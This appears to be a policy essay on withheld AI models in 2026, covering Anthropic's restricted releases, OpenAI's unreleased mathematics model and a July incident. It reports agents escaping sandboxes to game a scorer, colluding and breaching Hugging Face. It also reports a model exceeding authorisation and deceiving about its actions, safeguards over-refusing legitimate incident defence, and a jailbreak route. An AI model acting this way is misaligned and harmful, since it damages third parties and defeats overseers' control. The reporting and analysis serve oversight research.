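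Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, tricks that defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thought preventing them all was probably impossible, so it began keeping all users' exchanges with these models for 30 days to detect attacks, including those of businesses that would have preferred it to keep nothing.

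The restrictions on biology withheld a capability that scientists would have valued. In one test based on unpublished data, several models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Doctors use this type of virus to deliver gene therapy. Anthropic's new models did better than specialised protein models, though nobody had trained them for the task. This success by general models weakens the assumption that science can get what it needs from narrow systems alone. It also increased Anthropic's concern, because the same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus.

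Anthropic's own scientists could use Mythos 5 for biology without waiting for permission. The company reports that the model made parts of its drug-design work about ten times faster, and that the work produced strong candidates for nine of 14 target proteins. In blind comparisons, its scientists preferred the model's molecular biology hypotheses to those of earlier models about 80% of the time. A laboratory working independently also found evidence for one of these hypotheses, which proposed a new mechanism for a bacterial protein. These are the developer's claims about early research, and none of the drug candidates is a medicine, but they show how restricting access can give the developer a head start in science as well as protect the public.

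### Eighteen days without access

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department restricted the models much further by ordering Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the department used its national-security powers over exports. The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls on advanced AI models.

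American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. A laboratory in Boston that shows a controlled design to a visiting French engineer, for example, may need the same licence it would need to send the design to France. To apply this rule to a hosted model, the developer must know each user's nationality, which online services do not normally ask for.

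Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied with the order. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* emphasises that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Even so, everyone lost access, including Americans whom the order allowed to use the models and security teams that had been using Mythos 5 to repair critical software. Anthropic's other models remained available.

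According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic examined a demonstration that had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick.

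If that account is complete, the order did not fit the problem well. A trick that defeats a model's safeguards works for an American criminal as well as for a foreign one, and a ban based on nationality treats a hospital in an allied country like a hostile intelligence service. The government may have had other evidence that it did not share, and Anthropic objected to the lack of explanation. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear and fair rules based on technical facts.

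The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the department's letter, which told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models, including for deemed exports. Fable 5 was due to return worldwide the next day, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

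The episode is a poor test of what government control can do for safety, because it was short and nobody can count the attacks it might have prevented. It did show that the government could withdraw a hosted model within hours, even from the defenders for whom Anthropic had created the restricted version. Defenders who depend on such a model need a backup, or they may lose their advantage when they need it most.

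### From invitations to applications

Project Glasswing began with organisations that Anthropic had chosen. The company later let security teams apply through its Cyber Verification Program, which it expanded on 6 October to offer three levels of access. Glasswing members moved to the Specialized Access level. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that by November a separate Life Sciences Verification Program was also accepting applications from biologists.

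| Date in 2026 | Restricted version and its users | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview, for about 50 partners | None |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview, extended to about 150 more organisations | None |
| 9 June | Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners | Fable 5 |
| 12 to 30 June | Mythos 5 suspended | Fable 5 suspended |
| October | Mythos 5.1, for approved security teams and a small set of other vetted organisations | Fable 5.1 |
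| November | Mythos 5.2, for approved security teams and life scientists | Fable 5.2 |

The price has also fallen. Once their free credits ran out, approved users of Mythos Preview paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 and $40, so a small organisation that passes the checks can examine roughly three times as much code for the same money.

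Anthropic's own tests show that its restricted and public models now differ mainly in their safeguards. In a test of how often models can rediscover known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 succeeded 89.6% of the time and the restricted Mythos 5.1 succeeded 78.3% of the time. Opus 5.5, which is not a Mythos model, scored 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. A model that Anthropic offers with safeguards can therefore have more underlying ability in this area than one it had recently reserved for vetted users. If someone defeats the safeguards, most of the difference between the restricted and public models disappears.

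The safeguards reduce performance much less in ordinary scientific computing. On a test of research tasks done with software tools, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Biologists may still lose some usefulness, since a broad test contains many tasks that the safeguards never affect. But the small gap suggests that a developer can give most scientists nearly all of a model's usefulness and review applications only from the minority who need the rest.

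OpenAI also gave selected defenders greater access than the public, but it released its main models publicly from the start, with strict safeguards. Vetted defenders received more permissive versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 through a programme called Trusted Access. OpenAI did the same on a larger scale with GPT-6 Astra in September. It described Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety rules, and said that only a small group of testers would receive its full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

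Anthropic, by contrast, at first withheld all of Mythos Preview, including abilities in writing and mathematics that had little to do with its reasons for caution. This was safer while the safeguards were unproven, but it delayed uses that nobody considered dangerous. Since June, both companies have restricted particular abilities and released the rest to the public. Their published test results do not show which company has the stronger restricted model. On one simulation of cyberattacks, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and a model listed as GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but the two companies used different tasks.

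### Who should choose the recipients

Anthropic knows its models well and can act faster than a public body. But it also sells those models, and it has reasons to please some recipients. The launch partners Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with security companies that were not on the first list. This is a good reason for somebody without a stake to review Anthropic's choices. It doesn't show that Anthropic chose badly, since these companies protect a great deal of software.

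The criteria for choosing partners matter as much as who applies them. Anthropic estimated that an attack on most of its new partners could affect more than 100 million people. New Zealand has about five million people, so even an attack that affected all of them would fall far below that figure. Small countries benefit when a large supplier repairs software that they also use, but they cannot use the model on systems that only they run. The expansion to more than 15 countries reduced this problem but probably still left most countries without a partner of their own.

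Governments have a better claim than companies to make decisions about national security, but they are not neutral either. Axios reported in May, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. Meanwhile, OpenAI was helping American agencies and allied governments join its own programme. A month later, the export order excluded every foreigner at once. A hospital outside the United States could therefore lose a defensive tool through a decision that neither it nor its government had any say in.

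In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier argues that such decisions are more than one company's responsibility and will probably lead to regulation, which will take time to get right. In the short term, he wants developers to share more information with the wider community. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from companies and governments might be the best place for large projects of this kind. Such a body could publish its criteria, the number of applications from each country and its reasons for refusals without revealing any vulnerability.

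As with biological tools, applicants also need a way to appeal, especially those without a well-known employer. Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. It let volunteers who maintain open-source software apply for access through a separate programme. A fair system would need to measure how many of them are accepted, because they often have to write the patch.

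## OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model: publishing results and keeping the model

Anthropic lent Mythos Preview to outsiders it had vetted, but OpenAI gave outsiders no access to a general-purpose model that it began training in late August 2026. OpenAI's staff used the model on open problems in mathematics, and the company published the answers. This is the closest example in 2026 of keeping a general model in the laboratory and using it for science. OpenAI says it is working to release the model, without giving a date, and does not present the restriction as a lasting policy. On 29 November, 82 days after the first announcement, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described the model as not public.

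### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. They treat a fluid as continuous, not as a collection of molecules. For about 90 years, mathematicians have wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, even though viscosity (a fluid's internal friction) tends to smooth it out. No real fluid can do this, so the equations would stop describing the fluid at such a "blow-up". In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

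As Smithsonian Magazine explains, a solution must either prove that the flow always stays smooth or find one case where it doesn't. OpenAI announced such a case on 8 September in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The fluid starts at rest and a smooth external force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inwards, stretches out and speeds up without limit, while its total energy stays finite. The hard part was keeping the force smooth, because the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous and have to cancel precisely. The official problem allows such a force, but the proof does not settle whether a fluid could blow up without one.

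OpenAI started work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It ran many copies of the model as agents that could write code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. Nearly 100 of them first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Its staff also used Codex, the company's programming tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the start. The model produced the mathematical argument, while people chose the problem and steered the search.

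The Clay Institute has not accepted the proof. According to TVP World, the institute's rules require publication in an approved outlet, then at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

### Checking a proof without the model

Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it, which can take specialists months or years. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language in which the author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument as code. A small program checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. Anyone can run this program without having access to the model that wrote the proof or trusting its developer.

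Lean cannot check whether the code states the intended theorem. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproved, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly defined a prime as any odd number, Lean would accept a very short proof, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. People therefore have to read the definitions and the final statement. They also have to check that the proof adds no extra axioms and does not use Lean's "sorry" command, which skips a step.

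The Lean check made mathematicians confident that the Navier–Stokes result is correct, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). But it does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. A user asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the formal proof, but the written proof was still wrong.

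Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One step in the written paper claims that

‖N<sup>−1</sup>F‖<sub>m</sub> ≤ C ‖F‖<sub>m+4</sub>

while the closest step in the Lean code has m+5 in place of m+4. Here F is a periodic function, N differentiates it in a fixed direction, and N<sup>−1</sup> reverses that operation. The expression ‖F‖<sub>k</sub> is the largest size that F and its derivatives up to order k reach. The paper's version uses one derivative fewer, so it is a stronger claim, and Lean has not checked it.

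Bastounis and colleagues do not say the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore better supported than the published explanation of it. Mathematicians who want to use the paper's methods elsewhere would rely on steps that only human readers can check.

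### The 722 manuscripts

Later in September, OpenAI said that its model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems but did not name them. Some mathematicians complained that they could not assess the claim. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so the model did not solve 722 separate problems.

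International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the most ambitious claims, including proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

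About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 do not. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors. It made its first withdrawals on 7 October, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One manuscript had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and two others depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

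Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae also quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the papers he looked at had better citations. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the papers' publication began a new era and was more important than the Navier–Stokes result.

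Checking the results falls to specialists who did not ask for the work. If each of the about 216 main results without a formal proof took a specialist two weeks, reviewing them all once would take more than eight years of full-time work. OpenAI has promised to add more Lean proofs and to pay for workshops and conferences on the results, which should help if specialists have time to attend.

### A proof that the public could not read

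On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and released the model's output for two of them. One extended the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little area a needle needs to turn round, to any number of dimensions. The other disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast an algorithm can solve a certain problem.

The third concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another Millennium Prize Problem asks mathematicians to prove that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed that the model had proved the first part, but did not publish the 1,147-page proof. The company asked five outside physicists to decide what to do with the proof.

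On 10 November, after checking that the theorem in the Lean code corresponded to the problem, the physicists said they were satisfied and published the code, which is about a million lines long. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they still withheld the written proof without giving a reason, and that they said they "do not claim to fully understand" it.

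Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected the next day in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He pointed out that the official description of the problem rules out "weak existence", or showing that a series of approximations has some limit without establishing that limit's properties. In his view, OpenAI had done only this. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description, nevertheless called the result a "very important milestone". If Woit is right, OpenAI has not proved what it announced, even if every line of the code is valid.

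Woit also noted that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable explanations. Withholding the written proof therefore seems to have delayed outsiders very little once they had the code.

| Claim in 2026 | What outsiders could examine | Position by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, 8 September | A paper and a Lean proof | Theorem well supported, but the Lean proof does not match the paper |
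| 372 families of results, 6 October | 722 manuscripts, with Lean proofs of about 42% of the main results | Three manuscripts withdrawn and 14 revised soon after release, with many results still unreviewed |
| Kakeya and Exponential Time Hypothesis, 26 October | The model's output | Experts beginning to study them |
| Yang–Mills, 26 October | Lean code from November, but no written proof | Accepted by the five physicists and disputed by Woit |

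### Who deserves the credit

OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes project because of a rumour about the work of two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had worked on fluid equations for almost a year, with help from Claude and Codex. On 7 September they announced a blow-up for the Euler equations with an external force. Buckmaster then raised the concern that their unpublished work might have influenced OpenAI's model.

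Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes a statement in which Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on those sessions, and OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. He also said that OpenAI offered to let him write a paper about its result, but not with Alpöge, because Alpöge worked for a competitor.

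OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. It recognises that the pair were first to solve the forced Euler problem and points out that its own agents solved a different version, without a force. This is some evidence that the proofs are independent. But OpenAI also says it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Unless an outside auditor searches the training data for the drafts, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account.

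The dispute also affects other scientists who use AI tools. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) asks whether researchers can safely use a laboratory's tools for unpublished discoveries. *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* (Im, 2026) explains that the law may not protect them much. Copyright covers the wording of a proof but not its ideas, and trade-secret law may not apply if a court decides that the researcher gave up secrecy by entering the work into the tool. A developer that keeps its best model private is in an awkward position because it can outpace the researchers who buy its tools.

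Biologists have had a similar dispute. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. To confirm a claim about an enzyme, a laboratory has to make the enzyme and test it, and a failed test may mean only that someone made a mistake. Even a successful experiment would not show how much Claude contributed. To determine that, someone would have to compare the group's dated records with what the group told Claude and what Claude then proposed. If Claude already had the main findings, its correct answer would be weak evidence that it can make discoveries unaided.

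### What outsiders lose

The AlphaFold database covers nearly every known protein, but OpenAI had to select its 4,000 problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that the model had proposed its own problems, because some seemed too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI did not reply when the magazine asked.

A developer can let outsiders choose the problems its model works on without releasing the model. In February 2026, a group of leading mathematicians set ten research problems for a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company ran an internal model on all ten and published its attempts.

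Outsiders also cannot repeat the work. An advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of the computing and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts or the model's name. Even with the model, repeating the Navier–Stokes search would cost about $5.2 million at Anthropic's price for Mythos 5.2 of $40 per million output tokens, because the agents produced about 130 billion tokens on that problem. The other results needed so little computing that many universities could afford to repeat them if they had the model.

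Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that its model failed to solve. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems, which gives about 9%, does not produce a success rate. A full list of attempts would let mathematicians calculate the rate in each field and see which problems the model failed to solve. The list would be easy to publish and would reveal nothing about how to build the model.

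The effect on young researchers is harder to blame on secrecy. Doctoral students learn by working on open problems they can solve in a few years, and a model that solves hundreds of these at once takes away some of that training. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) recommend that mathematicians broaden what they teach and build tools designed for academic work. Releasing the model would not restore the lost problems and would probably lead to more being solved. But it would let a supervisor check whether a problem is too easy for a thesis before a student works on it for three years.

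The advisory group that OpenAI consulted before publishing the manuscripts asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that scientists cannot use, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). The Association for Human Mathematics went further and asked mathematicians to stop collaborating with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, shared the association's statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

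### The case for publishing results alone

In OpenAI's favour, anyone can read and reuse the manuscripts for free, and a theorem about fluids or needles is of almost no use to an attacker. But OpenAI calls the model that proved these theorems significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, whose full cyber abilities the company already restricts, so the model would probably be dangerous in the wrong hands. By publishing only the results, OpenAI shares part of the benefit without spreading the capability. It still bears the risk of running the model, which can be considerable, as its agents showed in July when they attacked the company Hugging Face.

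Published answers can also lead to more research. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that other researchers have already built on an unreleased model's disproof, in May, of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. But publication also gives rivals some help by showing them that a problem is within reach, and OpenAI itself began work on Navier–Stokes because of a rumour.

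This is a good argument against releasing the weights, but a weaker one against vetted access. Digital Watch's *Top institutes team up with Google DeepMind to spearhead AI-assisted mathematics* reports that Google DeepMind has given five research institutes access to its mathematical systems. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports Meta's claim that mathematicians solved five open problems with its Muse Spark model in an ordinary chat window. OpenAI could let a few mathematics departments use its model through a monitored service. The departments could then choose their own questions, repeat the published results and record the failures, while the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers.

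## The Hugging Face intrusion: harm from a model that was never released

Keeping a model's weights on the developer's servers stops outsiders from copying the model, but the model can still act on other people's computers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The incident is the most direct test so far of Hassabis's premise that developers can contain a general system while they study it.

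### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require a model to exploit a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, in a sandbox with no direct internet access. But many of the tasks were impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages with each other.

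About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The three researchers estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model and the other 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

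| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage |
| 8 July | With evaluations running again, agents resume contact |
| 11 July | Agents gain control of some Hugging Face servers |
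| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified attacker |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets it hosts for the public, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and report the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI (2026) later found that its agents had also used four accounts on other services. Agents then gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters between 13 and 19 July. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

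OpenAI first explained the attack as a search for the test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents already had answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, because they had reasoned that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scoring program did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their results. A few agents refused to take part and wrote that the attack was unethical, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined it.

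### Why the laboratory did not contain it

In principle, a developer that keeps a model to itself can watch everything the model does, but nobody at OpenAI had put together the information available inside the company. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages for 68 days before the alert of 19 July. The team that noticed some of this in May did not get the information to the people who handled the July outage. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

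The agents also ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI gives its customers. In later tests on ExploitGym tasks, OpenAI found that agents' attempts to compromise its infrastructure could become more than a hundred times less frequent when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. OpenAI also has software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but was not using it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from the incident.

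Even a hundredfold reduction in the share of agents that attack may not be enough when a developer runs very many agents. Suppose one agent in ten would attack a company's infrastructure without the usual safeguards, and one in a thousand with them. Among 20,000 agents with safeguards, about 20 would still attack. If the agents can communicate, a single agent that succeeds can help the rest.

None of this shows that releasing the research model would have been safer. Because OpenAI had not published the weights, it could deactivate the model, encrypt it and bar its own researchers from using it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part, which suggests that the test conditions mattered more than whether a model had been released. Developers have to test for dangerous abilities before a release too, so no release policy avoids this kind of risk. Laboratory-only use prolongs the risk, and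 increases it if the laboratory keeps building stronger models.

Using a model to prove theorems under monitoring may be much less dangerous than testing it on ExploitGym, where the task calls for hacking. To allow a comparison, developers would need to publish the number of serious incidents per million hours of agent work for the same model, both inside and outside the company. OpenAI has published details of particular incidents, but these do not give a rate.

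Commey's model of release decisions assigns open weights a one-time loss because nobody can recall them. The baseline sets the corresponding loss for controlled access at zero, though Commey varies it in other runs and notes that a compromised provider could cause one. After the July intrusion, zero looks too low for a model with strong cyber abilities.

OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training and holding back its largest planned run. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or evaluation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

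### The model that helped the defenders

Hugging Face wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models through their developers' servers. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

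This is good evidence that safeguards can block legitimate defence during an incident, and that an open model can do the work instead. It doesn't show that GLM-5.2 did better than a hosted model would have without those safeguards, because nobody gave both models the same log. The time saved is Hugging Face's own estimate, since nobody has compared the model's work on this attack with that of human analysts. Analysing a log may also be easier for a model than carrying out an attack, in which case defenders could do it well with open models that are weaker than the best hosted ones.

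Vetted access might have solved the problem of refusals, but OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for defenders only after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it could have used a hosted model with fewer restrictions. However, it would have had to send the stolen credentials in the log to an outside company, in this case OpenAI, whose agents had stolen them. Running a model locally avoided that, though it required hardware and expertise that a small hospital or charity may not have.

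Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose a model they can run themselves and test it before they need it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded more broadly that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company hosts open models, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it raised the problem with those models' developers.

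### What outsiders could examine

After the attack, outside researchers could run their own experiments on GPT-5.6 Sol but not on the research model. Wijk and colleagues investigated at OpenAI's invitation, without payment. They spent two days at the company, then returned twice, for six days in total. Each return visit led them to revise and expand their findings substantially, so a two-day investigation would have given a much poorer account.

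OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' work, and nine of its researchers spoke with them in some depth. But OpenAI set the dates they would examine, and their agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes the narrow period. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from redactions they disclosed.

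The investigators could not query the research model, which OpenAI said even its own staff could no longer use. They also had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making errors and could not rule out deception. Their account is still the best independent evidence about the incident, but other researchers cannot repeat the investigation without OpenAI's permission.

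### A shelved release and a model still in training

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model. In internal tests, the model had gone beyond what users had authorised and had been more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain added that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

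The decision protected the public from a faulty product, and OpenAI gave up a launch on the eve of its developer conference. But OpenAI had not necessarily stopped using the model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that the company planned to keep the underlying model and train it further by reinforcement learning. This training involves running a model on many tasks, often with tools, and the July agents had first learned to contact each other during training of this kind. OpenAI deactivated the research model behind the July attack. The public could use neither model, but training one further carried different risks from deactivating the other.

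An incident that September showed that training a model can be dangerous. On the 20th, another internal model reached a public chatbot during a training run that OpenAI had meant to keep offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The alert came much sooner than July's, which took weeks, but OpenAI took much longer to stop the run than its new rule for the most severe alerts allows. That rule tells staff to pause the activity if they cannot identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, though OpenAI may not have put this alert in that category. After the incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

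GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after OpenAI announced the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access. If GPT-6.2 came from the base model of GPT-6.1, withholding GPT-6.1 was a form of staged release, in which OpenAI used the delay to correct faults. Outsiders cannot measure how much the extra training improved the model, because they can test GPT-6.2 but not GPT-6.1.

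### Private capability and concentrated power

Secrecy would still be a concern if no agent ever escaped. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, they expect the most advanced systems to run first inside the companies that build them. Some systems may never leave those companies, according to a summary in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*. Skilled researchers are a company's scarcest resource, so it has a strong reason to give their work to its best model. Doing this in private hides its progress from rivals and regulators.

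Such a company could pull steadily ahead. Suppose its private model is three months ahead of anything the public can use, the low end of Hassabis's estimate. If the model speeds up the company's research by half while everyone else keeps the old pace, the company makes 18 months of progress in a year and extends its lead by six months. After two years its lead is 15 months. A short lead today is therefore weak evidence that leads will stay short. Sharing the model would let others speed up too.

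Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought consider the worst use of such a lead in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize a country have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, some of whom may refuse to help. AI systems that did their work would remove that check. Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. Leaders could build a workforce of AI systems loyal only to them, someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others come to rely on, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the best systems for planning, hacking or designing weapons. Internal-only use directly creates this exclusive access and makes disloyal systems harder for outsiders to find.

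One reply is that competition prevents such a lead. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's result on a difficult cyberattack test within weeks, and several companies now build models of similar strength. That is reassuring about the models outsiders can compare, but less so about internal ones, because nobody outside a company knows how far ahead they are. Narayanan and Kapoor's work on slow adoption suggests another reply, that a very capable model gives its owner little power until organisations change how they work, though hacking remains an exception.

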